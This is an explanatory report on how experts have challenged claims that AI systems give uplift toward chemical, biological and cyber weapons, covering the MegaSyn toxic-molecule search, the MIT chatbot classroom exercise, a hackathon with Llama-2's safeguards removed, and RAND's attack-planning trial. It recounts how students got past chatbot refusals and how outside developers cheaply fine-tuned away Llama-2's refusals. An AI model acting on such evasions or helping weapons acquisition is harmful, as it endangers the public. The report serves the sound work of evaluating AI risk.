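# How domain experts have changed claims about dangerous AI capabilities

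## What a capability claim asserts and how specialists can test it

Since 2022, researchers and AI companies have claimed that AI systems can help people make chemical or biological weapons, break into computers or distort elections. A capability claim is a statement like these, that an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm or can help someone do it. Companies act on such claims. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Specialists in the relevant fields have disputed many capability claims, and the disputes have changed both the claims and the tests behind them.

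Much of the disagreement comes from running two statements together. "This model can explain how to grow a virus" is a statement about a model. "This model makes a biological attack more likely" is a statement about the world, and it needs a chain of five links:

1. The model produces the relevant output.
2. The output is correct.
3. A person can use it.
4. That person could not have got it otherwise.
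5. The missing knowledge was what held the person back.

If any link breaks, the statement about the world loses its support, even if the statement about the model stays true.

A biological attack requires much more than the information a model can output. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack as a sequence that runs from a malicious intention through an idea, a genome sequence and a live organism to culturing, testing and release. Information helps mostly near the start. OpenAI invited outside specialists to probe its model GPT-4 before the 2023 launch, and its account of the tests listed information as only one of the "ingredients" a weapon needs. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher on AI evaluation, doubted that doing the research was the biggest roadblock for a would-be attacker (quoted in Gaulkin, 2023, *What happened when WMD experts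 tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*).

### Risk compared with what?

The fourth link rests on the principle that only the risk a model adds to existing alternatives counts. The best-known version comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), mostly computer scientists and policy researchers, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the danger of releasing an open model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what search engines, closed models and older software already pose. They set out six steps for an analyst: name the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk that exists without the model, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, assess how easily new defences could meet it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier misuse studies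 against these steps and found six incomplete. They considered those studies insufficient on their own to show added risk, but did not call them wrong. A pseudonymous 2023 essay, *Propaganda or Science*, had already raised the questions of where else an attacker could find the information and what part the model plays in the total chain of risk.

The principle can raise an estimate of risk as well as lower it. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open model to a particular victim with far less skill than Photoshop required, and the defences were poor. Both judgements date from February 2024, and the one on software flaws in particular depends on how good the models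 are.

The baseline is what the people using an AI system could do without it, usually with the internet alone. Uplift is the improvement over the baseline that access to the system causes. A threat model is a description of who would cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources.

A baseline also requires a threat model, which specifies who "the same people" are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares what lone actors, organised groups and states gain. A lone actor gets information and troubleshooting help but still lacks hands-on skills. An organised group can pool skills and turn the same information into working capacity. A state gains proportionally little because it already has experts, but a small gain might matter more there because it also has laboratories. Most company policies focus on novices. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from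 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets the agreed danger line at significant help to non-experts "as compared to other baseline resources".

Organisations use the term "uplift" less consistently than these definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute for help to bad actors, and OpenAI for differences between versions of a model. The paper proposes a template for sound claims, which many public claims would fail to meet. A claim should state which people improved, on which task, by how much (and with what margin of error), compared with what, and over what period.

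### A worked example: 10% and 15%

Suppose a researcher gives 200 novices a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. The researcher randomly assigns 100 of them to use the internet and the other 100 to use the internet plus an AI model. Ten succeed in the internet-only group, and fifteen succeed in the group with the AI model.

In the example, the difference is 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points, or one extra success for every twenty people who use AI. The ratio is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, or 50% more successes. "AI raises success by 50%" and "AI raises success by 5 points" therefore describe the same result, and a writer can choose whichever sounds more alarming or more reassuring. The ratio doesn't show the starting rate, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 is "50% more", and so is a rise from 40% to 60%. If readers see only the difference, they can't tell how large the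 gain is relative to the starting rate. Five points is a new ability if almost nobody succeeded before, but a convenience if 80% already did. Readers need both success rates, and to judge the danger to the public they also need to know how many people would try, which no trial measures.

Even if the AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in more than a quarter of such trials. The 95% confidence interval, the usual margin of error, runs from about 4 points worse with AI to 14 points better. The researcher would need close to 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance (the study's statistical power) of detecting a real rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. The median study discussed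 in the interviews had only 110 participants. A trial of that size with a yes-or-no outcome would usually report "no significant difference" whether the AI did nothing or raised the success rate from 10% to 15%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks with different scoring. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a sign of a wholly new capability. That seems hasty for small groups, because ten people who each have a 10% chance of success will all fail about a third of the time. A threshold set as a ratio can also be impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that Anthropic set one danger threshold at five times an internet baseline of 25%, which is 125%. Nobody can reach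 that if the maximum score is 100%, and Anthropic had not said what the maximum was.

### What each kind of test can reach

Four kinds of evidence recur in the disputes, and they bear on different parts of the chain.

| Link in the claim | Benchmark | Expert red-team exercise | Randomised trial | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if records survive |
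| The output is correct | Yes, where the answer is known | Yes, by expert judgement | Indirectly, through results | Only if the attempt worked |
| A person can use it | No | Weakly | Yes, for the people and task in the trial | Yes, for that person |
| The person could not have got it otherwise | No | Rarely | Yes, against the chosen baseline | Rarely |
| Missing knowledge was the obstacle | No | By judgement only | Only if the trial keeps the other obstacles in place | Partly, by reconstruction |

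A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which AI systems receive a score. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that while a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, a high score is ambiguous. In one biology benchmark they examined, models must find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, a task that a real attacker could avoid by downloading the correct protocol. High scores can also come from memory, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many models may have trained on the test questions.

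Even a low score is reassuring only if the tester did enough elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and practice needed to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists typical methods, such as letting the model run code or choosing the best of many answers, and cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should try as hard as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that there is no clear point at which to stop. A critic can therefore nearly always say that a tester who found nothing did not try hard enough.

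In a red-team exercise, people try to get harmful output from a model any way they can. Specialists help because they can recognise a dangerous answer and follow it up. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher whom OpenAI invited to test GPT-4, told Gaulkin that she had spent about ten hours trying to judge whether the model was much more dangerous than Google. She thought it wasn't, but nobody had run a rigorous comparison. Such comparisons are often missing. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming usually stops once harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could do something with it. Red-teaming can therefore prove that a model produces dangerous output, but not how much that output would help an ordinary user.

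A randomised trial addresses that question directly by assigning people by chance to work with or without the AI system and comparing the results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked people with a little scientific education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using a search engine and some using a model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, yet the team confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological domain. A benchmark or a red team would have shown the expert-level quality but not how it compared with plans written using a search engine.

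Trials have their own gaps, and most concern whether missing knowledge was really the obstacle. Anthropic ran planning trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet. The company acknowledged that writing a plan involves no materials and little tacit knowledge (skill learned by doing that is hard to put into words). Its 2024 laboratory pilot did involve bench work, but it had only eight participants and used fairly basic procedures. Everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. When both groups succeed, the natural reading, given in the essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, is that the AI made no difference. Anthropic also inferred that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many had suggested, but easy tasks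 would explain the result equally well.

The comparison between groups with and without AI can also be flawed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers, so an "internet only" group may get AI help without asking for it, and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Either would make uplift look smaller than it is. Safeguards can also affect the results. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking tasks in a RAND trial for the UK institute. The model refused requests from half of those with AI. On the easiest attack sequence, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but the estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not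 statistically significant. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Anthropic's planning trials, because this trial tested models with their guardrails on and Anthropic's tested one with them off.

Researchers disagree about how strong a trial's evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect, on the grounds that false alarms could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and want larger samples, because they think missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Statistics cannot settle which mistake is worse, but both works recommend reporting effect sizes with margins of error, which let readers apply their own standard.

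Incident data records what people have actually done with AI, so when harm has occurred, it covers the whole chain. The fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues discussed are the clearest case, because the victims are real and the tools are known. But an incident seldom reveals what the offender would have managed without AI. A lack of reported incidents is also hard to interpret. Developers of open models cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines, and a rare type of catastrophe would have no incidents on record until the first one happened.

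### Objections, outcomes and experts

The specialists' objections fall into three groups. Some say that the claim has the wrong baseline or none. Others say that the test was unrealistic because the task was too easy, the defences were missing, or students stood in for criminals. Ho and Berg note that a laboratory trial may overstate uplift by supplying equipment an attacker would have to find, and may understate it by giving participants less time and less reason to persist than a real attacker has. The third group says that the conclusion covers more than was tested. An unnamed practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, for example, that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

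The remaining objection is that the people making a claim lack the relevant expertise. Peppin and colleagues found that much of the evidence on AI and biological risk came from computer science, with little cross-citation between AI safety papers and established work on managing biological risks. This is a reason to examine a claim more closely, starting with the steps an outsider is most likely to get wrong, but it doesn't show that any of those steps is wrong.

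A dispute over a claim can have several outcomes, and one claim can go through more than one of them. The authors may withdraw the claim or narrow it, for example from "helps people build a weapon" to "helps people plan one". Someone may retest it with a better study design. The claim may be upheld, meaning it survives the objection, or it may stay unresolved because nobody has produced the evidence to settle it.

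In this report, a domain expert is someone whose training or daily work is in the field where the harm would occur, such as a virologist for viruses, a penetration tester for break-ins or a political scientist for elections. This expertise is narrow; Gupta and colleagues, for example, used separate panels to grade the science of an attack plan and its chances of escaping the police. Other kinds of expertise also matter, since a statistician who has never worked in a laboratory can spot a missing control group. Several influential critics in the disputes were statisticians, computer scientists or pseudonymous writers, and their arguments have to be checked differently from a virologist's account of laboratory work.

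The eight disputes that follow all took place in public, so they are not a representative sample of capability claims. They leave out claims that nobody challenged, errors that a reviewer caught before publication, and studies that companies or governments kept private. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. How often the critics prevailed in these eight cases is therefore weak evidence of how often capability claims are wrong.

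## Chemists and the 40,000 predicted toxic molecules

In 2020 Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference where scientists and arms-control specialists discuss how new research might be turned into weapons, invited a small North Carolina drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak. The company's scientists had always steered their software away from toxic molecules and had never thought about doing the opposite. For the talk they reversed that part of the software, and in under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's toxicity threshold, including the nerve agent VX. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described the experiment. Two of the four authors worked for the company, and the other two were specialists in dual use, meaning research that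 can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

The authors did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether anyone could make them. They claimed that an ordinary drug-design tool can be used to design poisons with little effort. They also made the much stronger claims that such tools "dramatically lower technical thresholds" for producing dangerous substances and that a machine able to create a chemical weapon without human help is "entirely feasible". Critics mostly accepted the first claim and disputed the stronger ones.

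### How the software searches

The company's program, MegaSyn, combines a generator with a set of predictors. The generator, trained on a public database of mostly drug-like molecules, proposes plausible new ones. Each predictor is trained on molecules with a known effect and estimates that effect for untested molecules. One predictor estimates how strongly a molecule will act on a chosen target in the body. Another estimates the lethal dose, the amount that would kill half of a group of test animals. The program combines the estimates into a score, which it uses to guide the next round of proposals.

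In simplified form, a search for drugs uses

score = predicted activity − predicted toxicity,

and the reversed search uses

score = predicted activity + predicted toxicity.

Fabio Urbina, who ran the search, told Chemistry World that the team realized within five minutes of discussion they only had to flip an inequality sign in their code.

The six-hour figure covers only computing time. The company had already built MegaSyn and, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, had used it to look for medicines that act on the same enzyme as VX. A novice starting from nothing would need longer, though the researchers pointed out that similar open-source software and toxicity data were freely available. The experiment had no baseline of a chemist working without the program.

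### What "predicted toxic" means

The best evidence that the predictions had some value is that the search found VX and several other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, answered critics who asked what the work was worth without laboratory tests. He considered the rediscovery of VX both a validation and a good place to stop. The rediscovery does show that the search reached the right region of chemistry. But the team had deliberately steered it towards compounds like VX, and finding a few known poisons there is weak evidence of how many of the other molecules are poisonous.

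Urbina conceded to Chemistry World that the list must contain false positives. Even a good predictor can produce many of them when toxic molecules are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator produces 100,000 molecules, of which 1,000 are toxic enough to meet the threshold. The predictor flags 900 of those, but it also flags 2% of the other 99,000, which is 1,980. The list then has 2,880 entries, and more than two thirds of them are false positives. A search that keeps the highest scores makes this worse, because a molecule can score highly either because it is very toxic or because the predictor badly overestimates its toxicity.

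The new molecules were also unlike the predictor's training data. That data consisted mainly of pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and the authors reported that the new molecules occupied an entirely separate region of molecular properties. They presented this as a striking result, but it is also a reason to doubt the claim that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. That claim depends on the predictor's estimates, and the predictor had few measurements of similar molecules on which to base them.

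Predictions about molecules unlike those in the training data can still be useful, however. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) trained a neural network to predict how readily molecules dissolve in a fat-like liquid rather than in water. When they removed the molecules with the top tenth of values from the training data, the network ranked unseen molecules in that range about as well as before. This property is harmless and much simpler than lethality in an animal, and ranking molecules correctly is easier than estimating a lethal dose. The unreliability of such predictions is therefore a reason to doubt any particular number in the 2022 paper, and certainly the comparison with VX, but it doesn't show that the search found nothing new.

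Outsiders can't work out the error rate themselves. Ekins recalled that the journal and its reviewers, who had seen the technical detail, asked the authors to remove much of it before publication. Laboratory tests would establish the error rate, but someone would have to make candidate nerve agents to run them. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the authors were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat.

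### From the paper to the headlines

Much of the coverage dropped the word "predicted". A newsletter item, *AI Designs Chemical Weapons*, said the model had "generated 40,000 toxins". Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) described a program "spitting out deadly designs" and switched from chemical weapons to "bioweapons". The radio programme Radiolab called its episode *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), although the researchers had only structures, with no instructions for making them. OECD's *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, did keep the word "potential".

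The error persisted after the first week of news coverage. That July, the authors published a one-page follow-up in the same journal, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), *A teachable moment for dual-use*. In August, two of them appeared on a Lawfare podcast, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*. Its introduction stated that the model could design thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as VX. The original paper had said only that many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic.

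The alarming tone began with the authors, who had called their experiment a "proof of concept for making biochemical weapons" and their altered program a "generator of likely deadly molecules". Ekins blamed some of the confusion on the journal, which released the paper early by mistake, so the authors learned of its publication from blogs and had no chance to brief reporters. He also thought the work drew more attention because a country known for using chemical weapons was waging a war at the time.

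### Whether anyone needs a new nerve agent

Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes on scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are already so toxic that more toxic ones might make no real difference, and that good chemists had long been designing new molecules. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022), who works with such models, made the same case at greater length. He argued that anyone in the field knew a program built to avoid toxic molecules could be made to design them, and that nobody has much reason to use the results. In his view, old agents kill effectively, and existing antidotes would still work against a new nerve agent because it would attack the same enzyme. An attacker who uses a familiar agent can also deny responsibility more easily.

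History mostly supports this objection for terrorists. The Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, which governments had known about for decades. The objection fits states less well, because the Soviet Union developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, long after VX existed. Von Csefalvay conceded that an attacker would also value a new agent that needed no internationally controlled ingredients or that escaped normal detection, but he thought the models of 2022 were no help with either. The objection is therefore strong against the headline about molecules deadlier than VX, but weaker against the paper's other warning, that route-planning software might find ways around the lists of controlled chemicals.

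### Design is not production

Predicting a toxic molecule's structure is an early step towards a weapon. According to Campbell and colleagues, someone must then plan a synthesis, obtain the ingredients and equipment, make and purify the substance, produce enough of it, test it and deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought it was premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it helped people develop weapons.

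Drug companies face the same gap between a promising molecule and a usable product, even with far more money and no need to hide. Von Csefalvay noted that many promising drug candidates fail because nobody can make them cheaply at scale or because they don't work in patients. A weapon must also survive storage and behave predictably after release, and the 2022 search did not score molecules on either. Chris Bassil, a medical and doctoral student, concluded in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that if AI alone has not delivered miracle medicines, it probably won't deliver apocalyptic poisons soon either.

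Urbina and colleagues had admitted that they did not assess whether the molecules could be made. They argued that hundreds of companies make molecules to order with few checks, and that laboratories were starting to automate the work. This was a forecast, and they offered no evidence that any supplier would have accepted such an order. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, took a middle position in Scientific American. She thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon. But it could do so only for a group already able to carry out the steps after design, and such a group needs the least help with design.

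### What the chemical weapons inspectors concluded

Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the international treaty banning these weapons, had been following computing in chemistry since 2012. In 2025, a working group of 15 specialists from 14 countries spent a year studying AI. The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the 2022 experiment more carefully than most newspapers had, referring to molecules "predicted to have very high toxicity". It concluded that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemistry. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, similarly treats the experiment as proof that the software is easy to redirect, not that the molecules are toxic.

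The working group agreed with the critics that would-be makers of nerve agents had needed extensive tacit knowledge for troubleshooting and scaling up production, as well as ingredients, equipment and suppliers. It was less sure that this would remain true, because AI now helps with some of this work. Synthesis-planning programs propose a sequence of reactions and suitable conditions, and some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are. The programs reduce the time and skill needed to plan a synthesis, but they don't supply the ingredients or carry out the work.

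Automated laboratories could eventually close part of that gap. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider's robots do the experiment. Researchers at RAND have identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. The working group warned that a customer might in principle design and make a complex molecule without touching a chemical, which would leave inspectors who track purchases of chemicals and equipment with incomplete information. But an attacker would have to go through the provider, which can check identities, keep records and refuse work.

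The group based these judgements on published research and 26 presentations. It did not run a trial to measure whether AI helps people make toxic chemicals. But its report shows that specialists now take seriously a route from design to production that the 2022 paper only sketched.

Several of the group's 16 recommendations follow from this. The group said the OPCW should keep a list of companies selling synthesis-planning software, paying most attention to products open to anyone, and should draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities. It also proposed that the OPCW use AI to map the chemistry around known agents and look for routes that avoid controlled ingredients. This would resemble the 2022 experiment, but for defensive purposes. It would also cover stability and detectability as well as toxicity, which addresses one of von Csefalvay's complaints. These proposals are not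 yet settled policy. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the findings, stressed that political decisions remain with the OPCW's Director-General and its member states.

### Safeguards and company tests

Urbina and colleagues had proposed restricting access to models and data, and they promised to do so for any models they released. Von Csefalvay objected that controls would hamper honest researchers without stopping a determined state. Newer work by Campbell and colleagues suggests that the choice of control matters. Deleting sensitive records from a dataset often failed, but it worked better to replace sensitive molecules with similar ones so that the network learned slightly wrong information. With a tenth of the data marked sensitive and the strongest setting, accuracy fell by 100% for the sensitive molecules and by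 12% for the rest. When half the data was sensitive, the falls were 77% and 38%, a large loss of accuracy for legitimate users. The method has not been tested on toxicity data, and its inventors expect it to hinder individuals and small groups more than states.

AI companies mostly evaluate general-purpose language models, which can explain and plan, whereas MegaSyn only proposed structures. A trial of attack plans by Amazon and Nemesys Insights did not confirm a material gain for chemical attacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes company policies as covering only severe, large-scale catastrophes, and gives a biological weapon as its example. Many chemical attacks are smaller. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) lists assassinations among the recent uses of chemical weapons, and a model could help with an assassination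 without crossing a threshold written for mass casualties.

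## Pandemic-risk studies without an internet comparison, and the controlled studies that followed

In 2023 the debate shifted from programs that design poisons to chatbots that answer questions about viruses. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two papers that year on whether chatbots could help people obtain a virus that might cause a pandemic. Neither study had a comparison group that attempted the same task with only the internet. In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study with such a group, and neither found a statistically significant effect. All four studies tested models from 2023, which were far weaker than those of late 2026.

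### An hour in an MIT classroom

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described an exercise in the MIT course Safeguarding the Future. Students without a science background and some instructors worked in three groups of three or four people. They had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Google's Bard and several open models.

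The chatbots suggested four viruses, including the 1918 influenza strain and smallpox. They explained that scientists can build some viruses from synthetic DNA, pointed the students to published protocols, and said that some DNA suppliers don't check their orders. One group learned that people who lack the laboratory skills can hire a contractor. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks that are easy to find online. The third group phrased its questions as worries about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

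Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists have credibly identified such agents, even to people with little laboratory experience. But they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process and had overlooked one of the requirements for making smallpox. They also thought a deliberate pandemic from any of the four viruses was unlikely. Smallpox would certainly cause one if someone released it, but non-scientists could not get it, and the team doubted that the other three would spread well enough. The students ran out of time before they could ask for help with a protocol. In a note on methods, the team described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, without repeated prompts or detailed records. The evidence was what each group reported at the end of the hour.

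Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who conceived the exercise, and his colleagues were qualified to judge the answers, and they found that the chatbots had picked the same protocols an expert would. That is reasonable evidence that the models' output was relevant and mostly accurate. But the students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so nobody knows which of the discoveries needed a chatbot.

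### A hackathon with the safeguards removed

Four months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), again with Esvelt as senior author, studied open models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download the model's weights (its trained parameters) can undo that training. The team compared two versions of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model that was then the largest with public weights. One was Meta's "Base" version. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", came from outside developers who had spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a model that had cost Meta millions to train. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 more tuning Spicy on virology papers.

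Seventeen people from the Boston area took part, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. None specialised in virology. They posed as bioterrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus, which the team chose because most people now have some immunity to it through its modern descendants, making it a poor weapon. The team told participants to make their intentions obvious so that a 2023 model that refused their requests could stand in for a future model with reliable safeguards, which would also refuse them.

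Base almost always refused to help, while Spicy almost always tried. The team checked the chat logs against a private list of the information needed along several routes to the virus. Nobody found everything on any route within the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. Members of the team, who knew the subject, could get Spicy to guide them along the easiest route in 30 minutes if they ignored its mistakes. The participants couldn't recognise those mistakes as easily and wasted considerable time on invented references and wrong facts.

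The team concluded from this that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would enable more people to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for catastrophic misuse and to carry insurance against it. They acknowledged that openly releasing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good.

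This study compared a guarded model with an unguarded one, and it is good evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply. It can't show uplift, because the team drew its list of necessary information from websites and scientific papers, so an internet user could in principle have found all of it. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that models make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people attempt more when a task looks feasible. A group with only a search engine would have directly tested the claim about speed and ease.

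### The substitution and blocker principles

That autumn the essay *Propaganda or Science*, published under the pseudonym 1a3orn, criticised both papers. 1a3orn states no credentials in biology or any other field. Credentials matter little for the essay's main objection, that the papers lacked control groups, but they matter more where it discusses what makes biological weapons hard to build.

The author followed up every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, on the dangers of releasing powerful models openly. Some led to background material, and others to statements by Anthropic based on data nobody outside the company could see, or to an overview that called the risks "still largely speculative". The only experiment on whether chatbots help non-experts was the MIT classroom exercise, which other policy documents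 also cited.

The essay proposed two minimum requirements for evidence of this kind:

- **Substitution:** the model provides information that people could not easily get from the internet, textbooks or other sources.
- **Blocker:** the lack of that information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon.

These correspond to the fourth and fifth links in the chain behind a capability claim. To illustrate the blocker principle, the author compared biological weapons with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so controlling uranium works better than censoring physics textbooks. In the essay's hypothetical example, 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in something other than knowledge, so a model could remove at most 0.1% of it. The essay cited one paper arguing that development work is a much bigger obstacle than basic knowledge,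 but did not measure the obstacles itself.

On whether internet search could substitute for AI, the author reported that a handful of Google searches had turned up most of the alarming material from the classroom exercise. Like the exercise, this was not a controlled experiment, because someone who has read the paper already knows what to search for. A better argument was a thought experiment in which internet search arrived only in 2020. Researchers could then have written the same warning about Google, that it gives people quick access to material they once had to look for in printed journals. Few people would accept this as a reason to ban search engines.

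Another complaint concerned the virology tuning. If Spicy had learned its dangerous answers from published papers, the papers were as much the source of the danger as the model was. Gopal and colleagues stated in their revised version, posted on 1 November, that the tuning had not appreciably improved the model. According to the essay, however, the paper included no experiment to show this.

The essay's weakest argument was about motives. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, had funded the hackathon and several of the organisations in the trail of citations. The author suggested either that the foundation had wanted real answers and got poorly designed studies by accident, or that it had paid for studies to cite in support of a ban on open models. The essay has no evidence to distinguish these explanations, and neither would show that a particular finding was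 wrong. Commenters also pointed out that the policy paper had not called for banning existing models, and that a footnote said so explicitly.

### What an author of the hackathon paper conceded

One of the hackathon paper's authors, replying online in a personal capacity, agreed that a Google-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed having one beforehand and decided against it. The author also accepted that, without such a group, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

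The author still defended the forecast about future models, arguing that a language model is useful because it acts as a cheap expert, even when every fact it gives is already public. As a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, the author had mostly asked senior students questions such as which protocol would show whether an experiment had worked. A model could now answer many of these. The author also challenged the sceptics to bet that language models would have almost no effect on biology or drug research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who refused should explain why weapons work would be different.

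The critic answered that closed models already explained ordinary biology to anyone who asked, so restricting open models would protect the public only if explaining the explicitly harmful parts made a critical difference. The critic thought this unlikely. Another commenter, who had a degree in molecular biology, thought most of the obstacles were practical and worried more about trained people who turned malicious than about novices with a chatbot.

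The bet fairly challenges anyone who thinks models will never help an attacker. But it concerns people who already have laboratories, colleagues and supplies, so winning it would not show that models help someone who has none of these. The exchange narrowed what readers could conclude from the paper but did not test the forecast. The author hoped that more rigorous work by RAND and others would help settle the matter.

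### RAND's fifteen teams

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked whether a model helps people plan a biological attack better than they could with the internet alone. They recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and put them in teams of three.

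Twelve of the 15 teams formed the main experiment. The intended mix was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each team played the part of attackers in one of four scenarios:

- a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe;
- a domestic terrorist group that wanted attention for its cause;
- a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies;
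- a private military company preparing the ground for an enemy's conventional campaign.

Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus one of two models that RAND did not name. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan.

Four biology experts judged whether the biology in each plan would work, and four security experts judged the operation, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After giving initial scores, they met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it first, then the expert who had given the highest, and everyone scored again after the discussion. Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biology and operations scores and took the square root, which penalises a plan with one fatal weakness. A plan with 3 on both counts gets 3, but a plan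 with 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, even though both have an ordinary average of 3.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). If access to a model had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 64% of such studies. None of the plans reached the range that RAND classed as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the language models of summer 2023 could not assist with planning a biological attack.

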